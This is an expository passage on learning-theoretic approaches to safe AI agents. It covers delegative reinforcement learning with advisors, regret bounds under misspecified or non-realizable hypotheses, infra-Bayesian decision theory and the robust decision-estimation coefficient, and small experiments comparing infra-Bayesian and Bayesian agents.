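In Kosoy's *delegative reinforcement learning*, the agent learns from an advisor instead of through dangerous experiments. In each round, the agent either acts itself or watches the advisor act. The advisor must never enter a trap, and in every state it must have a probability of more than some ε of taking an optimal action, but it can otherwise be mediocre. In a bandit problem, where every action is safe, an advisor that picks arms at random would qualify.

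The agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses, each of which covers both the environment and the advisor's behaviour. It works as follows:

- At the start of each interval it draws a hypothesis from its beliefs and plans to follow the best policy for it.
- Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action according to every hypothesis still under consideration. If so, the action is safe and the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
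- It permanently discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

This is a more convincing answer to Taylor's example than the one Kosoy gave in 2018. The agent might still sample the pro-war hypothesis, but it would not start a war while it was considering any hypothesis under which the advisor would never start one.

If the agent looks about h rounds ahead, its normalised regret under each hypothesis is at most C × (M/h)^¼, where C is a constant and

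M = N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + number of actions) × (t + 1).

Here t is roughly how many rounds' worth of reward a non-fatal mistake can lose. The number of delegations grows like h^¼, so making the horizon 10,000 times as long multiplies the delegations by ten. It also divides the regret bound by ten. With ten hypotheses, ten actions, ε = 0.1 and t = 9, M is about 460 million. Even if C is 1, the bound is uninformative unless the horizon exceeds M. Part of the dependence on N comes from dividing Bayesian regret by the prior weight 1/N, and Kosoy expects other kinds of bound to be possible.

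One objection to the proposal was that it assumes too much of the advisor. If the AI is halfway through building a nuclear reactor and the advisor doesn't understand reactors, the advisor's next action may be neither safe nor useful. Kosoy suggested that the advisor keep a diary of their reasoning, and the AI would learn to keep one too. The advisor would not build a reactor without an explanation of how it works, so the AI wouldn't either. This is plausible, but it still needs an advisor who can judge the explanation.

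Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee for the class of all computable environments. It leaves all exploration to a mentor and defers more often when it expects to learn more. They proved that, in the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor would from the same position, and its probability of deferring goes to zero. They tested it on a 10-by-10 grid in which each cell had a 20 per cent chance of being a trap that reduced its reward by 30 per step for ever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee received more reward than the mentor or any of three asymptotically optimal agents, and deferred on about 7 per cent of steps. The theorem doesn't guarantee safety, because Mentee could still enter a trap while acting on its own mistaken beliefs.

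Plaut and colleagues measure regret from the start, so a fatal mistake counts in full. Their agent can face infinitely many states and asks a mentor for help whenever its situation is unlike any it has seen. Both its regret and its number of questions grow more slowly than the number of time steps, T. The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar states. The guarantee is only relative to the mentor's performance, whereas Kosoy's agent approaches the best possible performance even with a mediocre advisor.

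The bound of Plaut and colleagues also gets much weaker as states take more dimensions to describe. With two dimensions, regret over T rounds grows like T^(5/6), so reducing the average regret tenfold takes a million times as many rounds. With ten dimensions, it takes 10²² times as many.

### Without an advisor

An agent that has nobody to ask may still know some safe actions. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes an *expanding safety envelope*, in which the agent explores the actions it knows to be safe, uses what it learns to identify more safe actions, then explores those. The proposal compares the agent with the best policy that uses only actions the agent could discover to be safe in this way. With a rich prior, however, an agent can rarely be certain that a new action is safe, so it would have to accept some risk or stop expanding the envelope.

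*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor but can abstain from acting in any round. An algorithm that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. If the situations the agent faces are independent draws from a fixed distribution, a cautious algorithm can achieve sublinear regret, although the bound again worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions. If every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to start exploring, and sublinear regret is impossible.

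Taylor proposes a fixed prior without a regret guarantee, which keeps both of the two-button environments and has the agent press whichever button has the higher expected utility. Nobody can do better with the panel as Kosoy described it. But the designers would then have to justify the prior directly, since an agent that presses the wrong button has no chance to use what it learns.

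## What can be guaranteed when the true environment was never considered?

If the true environment has a low prior weight, an agent may need a very long time to learn it. If the environment is not in the hypothesis class, its weight is zero, and more time may not help. Theorists call a learning problem *realizable* when the class contains the true environment and *non-realizable* when it doesn't.

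Most problems outside games and simulations are non-realizable. An agent is far smaller than the world around it, so it can't store an exact model of that world. The world also contains the agent, so an exact model would have to predict the agent's own actions, and the agent could then do the opposite. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a similar difficulty caused by other learners, called the grain of truth problem. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy with low regret against everything in that class may not belong to it. If both players use low-regret strategies from outside the class, each faces an opponent they never considered.

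### Low regret on every bandit

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example of an agent whose low regret inside its hypothesis class guarantees little outside it. The class contains only bandits. The agent has a good action with loss 0 and a bad action with loss 1, regardless of what it observes. It takes the bad action as long as its observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and switches permanently to the good action as soon as they don't.

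In a bandit, the alternation soon breaks. If 0 and 1 are equally likely after the bad action, the agent takes that action twice on average, and the average is at most 2.2 in any bandit, so the average regret per round over a million rounds is at most 0.0000022. But in an environment that produces 0, 1, 0, 1 forever, the agent loses 1 in every round. A looser version of the rule tolerates a few errors in the pattern, so with that version the agent would still do badly if the environment were slightly noisy.

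A larger class of environments only changes which pattern can trigger the bad action. Environments with finitely many hidden states can produce strict alternation, so an agent that has learned a class of them can't respond to alternation with the bad action. But no such environment reliably produces a 1 at exactly the square-free positions (those not divisible by 4, 9 or any other square above 1), so the agent could still respond to that sequence with the bad action. Because the sequence follows a simple rule, it is much more likely to occur in the real world than an arbitrary string of the same length.

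Ordinary algorithms can fail in a similar way to this agent, which nobody would deliberately build and training might never produce. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (2017) studies algorithms that assume payoffs are a linear function of d known features. It proves that any such algorithm with the optimal regret rate, d√T, whenever the assumption is true has regret proportional to T in some problem where a single arm departs from the linear model. To reach the optimal rate, an algorithm must rarely pull arms that look bad under the model. If one of those arms is the best, the algorithm doesn't pull it often enough to detect this.

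### False promises in Morse code

The misspecified Bayesian in the earlier market settled on the nearest model it had, but that doesn't always happen. Suppose a forecaster assumes that a coin has a fixed bias and starts with a uniform prior, but the tosses come out as 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. At the end of each run, the forecaster gives a probability of about 2/3 to the face that has just come up, which will not appear in the next run. Someone who always bet on the face the forecaster considered more likely would be wrong for the first third of every run, however long the game lasted.

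Bayes-optimality does prevent some bad decisions. Suppose the agent is certain that its actions don't affect its observations, and thinks every finite sequence of observations is possible. It will never take an action if another would be better whatever it observes, because switching would raise its expected utility.

This protection can disappear when the agent considers hypotheses in which its actions do matter. In another example from the same introduction, the agent also prefers some observations to others, so it would accept the loss from the bad action if that led to better observations later. In fact its actions don't affect the observations. The observations spell out a promise in Morse code that a long run of good observations will follow if the agent takes the bad action until a certain round. The agent does so, but the good observations never come. The observations then spell out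 an apology for the lie and another promise.

With some priors, the agent will obey again and again. These priors give fairly high weight to hypotheses in which one of the promises is true, and very little weight to any other explanation of the Morse code. A broken promise refutes only the hypothesis that this promise was true. The hypothesis that the next one is true is still consistent with everything the agent has seen so far, including the earlier lies. The agent stops obeying only when the promised rewards are too far in the future to matter, which may not happen until a substantial part of its expected lifetime has passed.

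None of these hypotheses contains a trap, because each promise concerns a limited number of rounds. The class can therefore be learnable, and the countable-class theorem then implies that the agent eventually does well in every environment in the class. But the class does not include an environment where false promises continue forever.

A more natural prior might not have this problem. In 2011, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane studied sequences in which every even-numbered bit is the same and the other bits can follow any pattern, even one that no computer could generate. They proved that a normalised version of Solomonoff induction eventually predicts the even bits with near certainty, even though the whole sequence may not match any of its hypotheses. But this result is about prediction, and an agent that acts might still obey the Morse code, because a large enough promised reward can outweigh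 a low probability.

### Bounds that depend on the distance from the class

One way to get a guarantee outside the class is to let it weaken as the truth gets further away. *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability* (2023) describes the most studied version, in which some function in the class must come within ε of the true average payoff for every action. According to *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (2021), regret in linear problems with d features must then grow like

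d√T + ε√d × T.

The first term is the usual regret from learning, and the second is the regret added by misspecification. The table uses ten features and an error of 0.01, and omits constants.

| Rounds | Cost of learning | Price of misspecification | Average regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 316 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 31,600 | 0.042 |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 3,160,000 | 0.033 |

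More data can't reduce the average below about 0.032. With a thousand features, the same error of 0.01 could cost 0.32 per round.

*Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* improves on this by measuring the error only over the situations the agent actually meets. Its algorithm doesn't need to know the size of the error in advance, but the error still adds to its regret in every round. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) points out that if a designer knows a model is wrong but has no limit on how wrong, the model effectively provides no useful structure, and sublinear regret is unachievable.

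In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) object that bounds of this kind typically require a model to be nearly right everywhere, whereas realistic approximations are often accurate only in particular regions. A self-driving car may have a good model of how cars move but a poor one of what each driver will do next.

An *agnostic* guarantee makes no assumption about the environment and compares the agent with the best policy in a given class. In reinforcement learning, such guarantees usually require an impractical amount of data. Kosoy and Pathak note that in bandit problems the regret grows like the square root of the number of policies. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are about 95 trillion ways to assign one action to each state, so if an agent treated each of these policies as an arm, its regret bound would be uninformative for the first 95 trillion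 rounds.

### A bet with Omega

Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism* to give guarantees that don't require a complete and accurate hypothesis. The podcast AXRP (2021) described it as a modification of Bayesian decision theory for situations where the true environment is outside the possibilities the agent can consider, or where the environment can simulate what the agent will do later and give it better or worse outcomes now as a result.

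A bet illustrates both. Omega, a very good predictor, asks one of two yes-or-no questions, A or B. The player can bet on yes, bet on no or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. The four possible pairs of answers to A and B are equally likely.

Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that Omega's choice of question has nothing to do with whether his answer is right. He expects to win 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05 per round, so he bets. But Omega can predict Bob's answers, and whenever Bob would get one of the questions wrong, Omega asks that one. Bob wins only if he would have got both right, which has a probability of 1/4. His true expected payoff is

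0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −$0.475 per round.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, uses a *credal set*, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions, meaning that it includes its boundary and any mixture of its members. Each distribution in her set makes the four pairs of answers equally likely, but the set allows every possible rule for choosing the question. Ingrid judges each option by its lowest expected payoff over the set. This is −$0.475 if she is willing to bet on both questions, −$0.50 if she is willing to bet on only one, and zero if she declines, so she declines.

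A Bayesian like Bob could also avoid these losses by considering the hypothesis that Omega picks questions he will get wrong. After winning only a quarter of his bets for a while, he would stop betting. Ingrid has the advantage of not needing to think of that hypothesis. Her caution also depends on how much Omega can predict. If she could answer by flipping a coin whose result Omega could not predict, she would be right half the time whichever question Omega asked, and would expect to win $0.05. Infra-Bayesian theory often rules this out by assuming that the environment may be able to predict or influence the agent's random choices.

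### Regret under an incomplete hypothesis

An ordinary hypothesis gives one probability distribution over observations for each action. In the simplest infra-Bayesian problems, a hypothesis h instead gives a credal set for each action. For example, h might require arm 1 to have an average reward of at least 0.7 and put no restriction on arm 2, except that rewards lie between 0 and 1.

An imaginary adversary chooses a distribution from the set in each round. It knows the agent's policy and can choose differently every time. Write V(h) for the highest expected reward per round that a single action can guarantee under h, which is 0.7 in the example. The *infra-regret* of a policy over T rounds is

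R(π, h) = T × V(h) − the lowest expected total reward of π in any environment consistent with h.

A hypothesis is true if the real environment always stays within its sets, so several hypotheses can be true at once. If the agent has low infra-regret under all of them, it earns at least roughly the highest V(h) among the true ones. An agent can therefore have a guarantee in an environment it never considered, provided it considered a true partial description of that environment.

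The guarantee is weaker than an ordinary regret bound because it compares the agent with V(h) instead of the best reward available. If arm 1 yields 0.7 and arm 2 yields 0.9, an agent that always pulls arm 1 has no shortfall relative to V(h), although it could have received 0.2 more per round. Under a hypothesis that allows anything to happen, every policy has zero infra-regret. A designer could therefore make infra-regret vanish by using only vague hypotheses, much as merging the two environments removed the trap from the two-button problem. The bound is useful only if the class contains true hypotheses that are fairly specific.

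Low infra-regret does not always rule out the earlier failures. Suppose that observing a 1 means a loss of 1 and taking the bad action means a further loss of 0.4. In the alternating environment, the agent with the flawed rule loses 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 per round. If its class contains only bandit-like hypotheses, the only true hypothesis is the one that allows anything. Under that hypothesis, the agent could lose 1 per round whatever it did, so a loss of 0.9 is no worse than V(h). *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* shows that this policy has low infra-regret across the whole class.

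A richer class of hypotheses works better. For the square-free sequence, it could include the hypothesis that every position divisible by 4 or 9 shows a 0, with no restriction on the rest. This hypothesis is true, though it leaves out most of the pattern. If it holds, an agent that always takes the good action loses at most 2/3 per round. In the real sequence, about 61 per cent of positions show a 1, so an agent that responds with the bad action loses about 1.01 per round. Its infra-regret is therefore about 0.34 per round, and any policy with low infra-regret on this class avoids the mistake.

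### The hot stove

That introduction calls the general guarantees "pretty weak", though better than those of classical learning theory. The guarantees allow an agent to waste any good luck that its hypotheses don't explain. Suppose an agent has learned that touching a hot stove burns its hand. The weather then improves and the agent finds a coin in its pocket. If none of its true hypotheses guarantees such luck, the infra-regret bound no longer rules out touching the stove, because the agent can do so and still do at least as well as V(h).

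Kosoy replied that an agent may need to touch the stove to explore, just as early chemists did things that looked foolish. The author answered that this agent had already been burned many times, and that it seemed odd for good weather to remove a guarantee about stoves. Kosoy agreed that the bound allows this behaviour but saw no reason to expect it from a natural algorithm. An agent that repeatedly picks a plausible hypothesis and follows a sensible optimal policy for it would touch the stove only if the hypothesis favoured doing so.

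That argument defends particular algorithms, not the regret bound. Kosoy suggested a stricter requirement, that the agent converge to a policy that stays optimal when a little noise is added to the true hypothesis. She then withdrew it, because two hypotheses can both be true when one is a more detailed version of the other, and there may be no policy that is optimal for both. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to keep occasionally repeating actions that have hurt it, such as touching a hot stove.

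### Does a set of priors unify the two standards?

Infra-regret measures the worst case within each hypothesis, but the agent still has many hypotheses. As with ordinary regret, one can average infra-regret over them with a prior or take the maximum. If the hypothesis class is countable, the earlier equivalence between low average regret and low regret under each hypothesis also holds for infra-regret.

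A reader asked Kosoy why anyone would assign probabilities to hypotheses but not within each one. Kosoy replied that the true environment may be too complex to include in the class of hypotheses, but the class probably contains a simplified description that is true of it. One could start with a simplicity prior over complete environments and replace each environment with a description that a computer can handle, which gives a probability distribution over incomplete hypotheses. Kosoy added that replacing the single prior with a set of priors would give a measure of regret that has Bayesian and worst-case regret as special cases.

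Pathak had proposed a similar measure for ordinary environments. For a credal set C of priors, it is

R(π, C) = the largest value of L(π, β) for any β in C.

This is Bayesian regret if C contains a single prior and worst-case regret if C contains every prior. In the A/B/S example, suppose C contains every prior that gives environment 1 a probability between w and 0.95. Action A then has a regret of 1 − w and S has a regret of 0.4, so the agent plays A if w is 0.7 and S if w is 0.5.

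This puts both standards in one formula, but a designer who chooses C must still decide how far to trust a prior. Making C smaller can't raise the regret, so a worst-case bound covers every choice of C, but a bound for one prior doesn't cover a larger set.

Kosoy pointed out that Pathak's measure also leaves the original problem of non-realizability unsolved, and Pathak agreed. Each hypothesis in that version is still a complete environment, so if the true environment is missing, no choice of priors over the others will add it; that requires incomplete hypotheses.

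### The robust decision-estimation coefficient

Appel and Kosoy ask which classes of incomplete hypotheses an agent can learn. To answer this, they adapt the decision-estimation coefficient that Foster and colleagues used for complete hypotheses.

Their agent has an estimate of what each action will lead to. In the classical version, evidence against a hypothesis is the distance between its predictions and the estimate. In the robust version, it is the distance from the estimate to the nearest distribution that the hypothesis allows, which is zero if the hypothesis allows the estimate itself. For a given estimate, the coefficient is

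dec(ε) = min over p, max over m, of the average of V(h) − the reward the estimate predicts,

provided the average squared distance is at most ε². The agent draws its action from p, and m gives the hypotheses weights that add up to at most 1. A hypothesis with a squared distance of 2ε² can still count, but with a weight of at most one half. Appel and Kosoy then take the largest value over all possible estimates.

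They prove that a version of Estimation-to-Decisions has an infra-regret of at most

2T × dec(ε) + total optimism + 2Tδ,

where δ is a small allowed probability that the estimates fail, and ε² is a bound on their total inaccuracy divided by T. Optimism is the amount by which the estimates overrate the agent's rewards, and it needs a separate term because an estimate can fit a true hypothesis and still be too high. Suppose h requires an arm to pay at least 0.7, and it really pays 0.8. An agent that keeps expecting 0.9 never contradicts h, but it may keep choosing that arm for rewards that never arrive.

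To control both errors, Appel and Kosoy generate the estimates with a simulated prediction market. Each hypothesis has a trader who makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's estimates are too far from it. Another trader, the pessimistic one, makes money if the market's estimates of rewards are too high. The algorithm sets prices so that the traders' total wealth never changes. If the estimates stayed bad, one of the traders would eventually own more than the market's total wealth, which is impossible. For 1,000 hypotheses, a million rounds and δ = 0.001, the total inaccuracy is at most about 14.5 and the total optimism at most about 5,400.

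There is also a lower bound, but it is further from the upper bound than in the classical theory. The table does not account for the difficulty of estimation.

| The coefficient shrinks like | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | Theorem does not apply |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

Together, the bounds show which classes allow regret to grow like T raised to some power below 1. The agent can achieve such a rate if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and the estimation errors grow more slowly than T, but no algorithm can achieve it if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε.

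### Reinforcement learning with an adversary

Appel and Kosoy apply this to robust Markov decision processes, where an adversary chooses each transition's distribution from an allowed set. They compare the agent's reward with the reward it could guarantee, not with that of the best policy in hindsight, because in some of these problems regret against the hindsight policy grows exponentially with episode length.

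Appel and Kosoy prove a bound of order H√(S³AT), up to logarithms, for S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T episodes. The best earlier bound was of order H²(SAT²)^(1/3). The new bound grows more slowly with T but faster with the number of states. Appel and Kosoy assume that the total reward per episode is at most about 1, which accounts for one of the earlier bound's factors of H. The table removes that factor, ignores constants and logarithms, and uses 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps per episode.

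| Episodes | New bound, per episode | Earlier bound, per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 6.4 billion | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 1 trillion | 0.002 | 0.005 |

On this comparison, the new bound is better only after about 6.4 billion episodes. Its algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could achieve a similar √T rate.

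Kosoy and Pathak found a polynomial-time algorithm for a simpler problem without states. Arms and outcomes are points in two balls, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the chosen arm and the average outcome must satisfy. The algorithm's regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate. Kosoy and Pathak had mostly proved a T^(2/3) bound themselves, and the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved it to √T.

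The algorithm keeps a region of arm-and-outcome combinations that it treats as possible. It picks the arm with the highest guaranteed score, and outcomes outside the region count toward that score with a penalty. It plays that arm until the average outcome is clearly inconsistent with the region, then expands the region to include the new evidence and picks again. The region needs to expand only about log T times, so the algorithm wastes few rounds on wrong guesses.

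Small changes make the problem NP-hard. One such change is replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes. For this and two other variants, finding the best arm is hard even when the agent knows which hypothesis is true. In another example, finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard. Nobody has yet found an efficient algorithm for the general setting of Appel and Kosoy.

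### A working infra-Bayesian agent

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small agent that uses these ideas. It stores a finite list of weighted probability distributions, each with a number added to its expected value, and evaluates a policy by the lowest total on the list. When an observation rules out some histories, the agent keeps the value it would have received in them by including it in the added number, so that its later choices stay consistent with its original plan. When the list has only one item, the agent updates by Bayes' rule, and it behaved identically to a Bayesian agent in four test bandits.

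In one experiment, an unknown process sets two arms' chances of winning afresh each round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It can fall short of the better arm by at most 0.3 per round, while an agent that always pulls arm 1 can fall short by 0.5. Aryal and colleagues compared the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesians that were certain of one extreme combination of chances. They acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also pull arm 2.

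Another test used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box if it expects the player to take only that box. The player can also take an open box containing $1. The agent followed the best policy, which is to take only the closed box when the predictor is more than 55 per cent accurate. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

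The main experiment has two arms that win 30 and 70 per cent of the time. In a risky world, the arm that wins more often also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The Bayesian agents assign a prior probability to the world being risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent considers both kinds of world without assigning them probabilities. Some Bayesians always take the action with the highest expected reward, and others use Thompson sampling.

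| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 |
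| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than Bayesians with a badly wrong prior, but no better than a greedy Bayesian with an accurate one. The wrong prior also had to be extreme for the Bayesians to do so badly. The figures fit runs of 100 rounds with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe per pull, so the risky arm loses 9.3 per pull on average. A Bayesian who knew which arm gave rewards more often would avoid the risky arm if it assigned a probability above 4 per cent to a risky world.

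The Bayesians in this experiment did consider the true kind of world but gave it too little weight, so it doesn't test non-realizability either. The first experiment comes closer, since the arms' chances of reward may change in ways that no fixed bandit describes. The agent works only on problems without states, with a finite number of outcomes and a small set of hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues note that its regret bounds still grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

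### Is worst-case reasoning too cautious?

A reader objected to infra-Bayesianism, arguing that nobody should choose a policy for how well it does if they have a stroke in the next few seconds, even though that could happen in the worst case. Kosoy replied that the agent assumes the worst only about what it can't learn. It can learn a hypothesis that limits the probability of a stroke and plan accordingly.

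In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent couldn't learn such a limit and lost 39.6 per run, close to the 40 it would lose by always pulling the worse arm. It avoided the better arm because that arm might be dangerous, so it got almost no evidence that the arm was safe.

Another reader said that people don't expect everything outside their control to go as badly as possible. One could build this into the hypotheses by limiting how much the agent loses on average from events it can't model. This would also help with the hot stove, because the agent's good luck would no longer exceed what its hypotheses guarantee.

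According to *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, the difficulty is choosing the period over which to average. If the period is a fixed number of rounds, a long enough run of bad luck refutes the hypothesis, even if good luck later makes up for it. If the period is the agent's whole lifetime, the class may stop being learnable. Suppose one hypothesis is that a stove will burn the agent a number of times equal to half the rounds in its life, and will then turn things to gold. The agent could test this only by spending half its life touching the stove, however long it lives.
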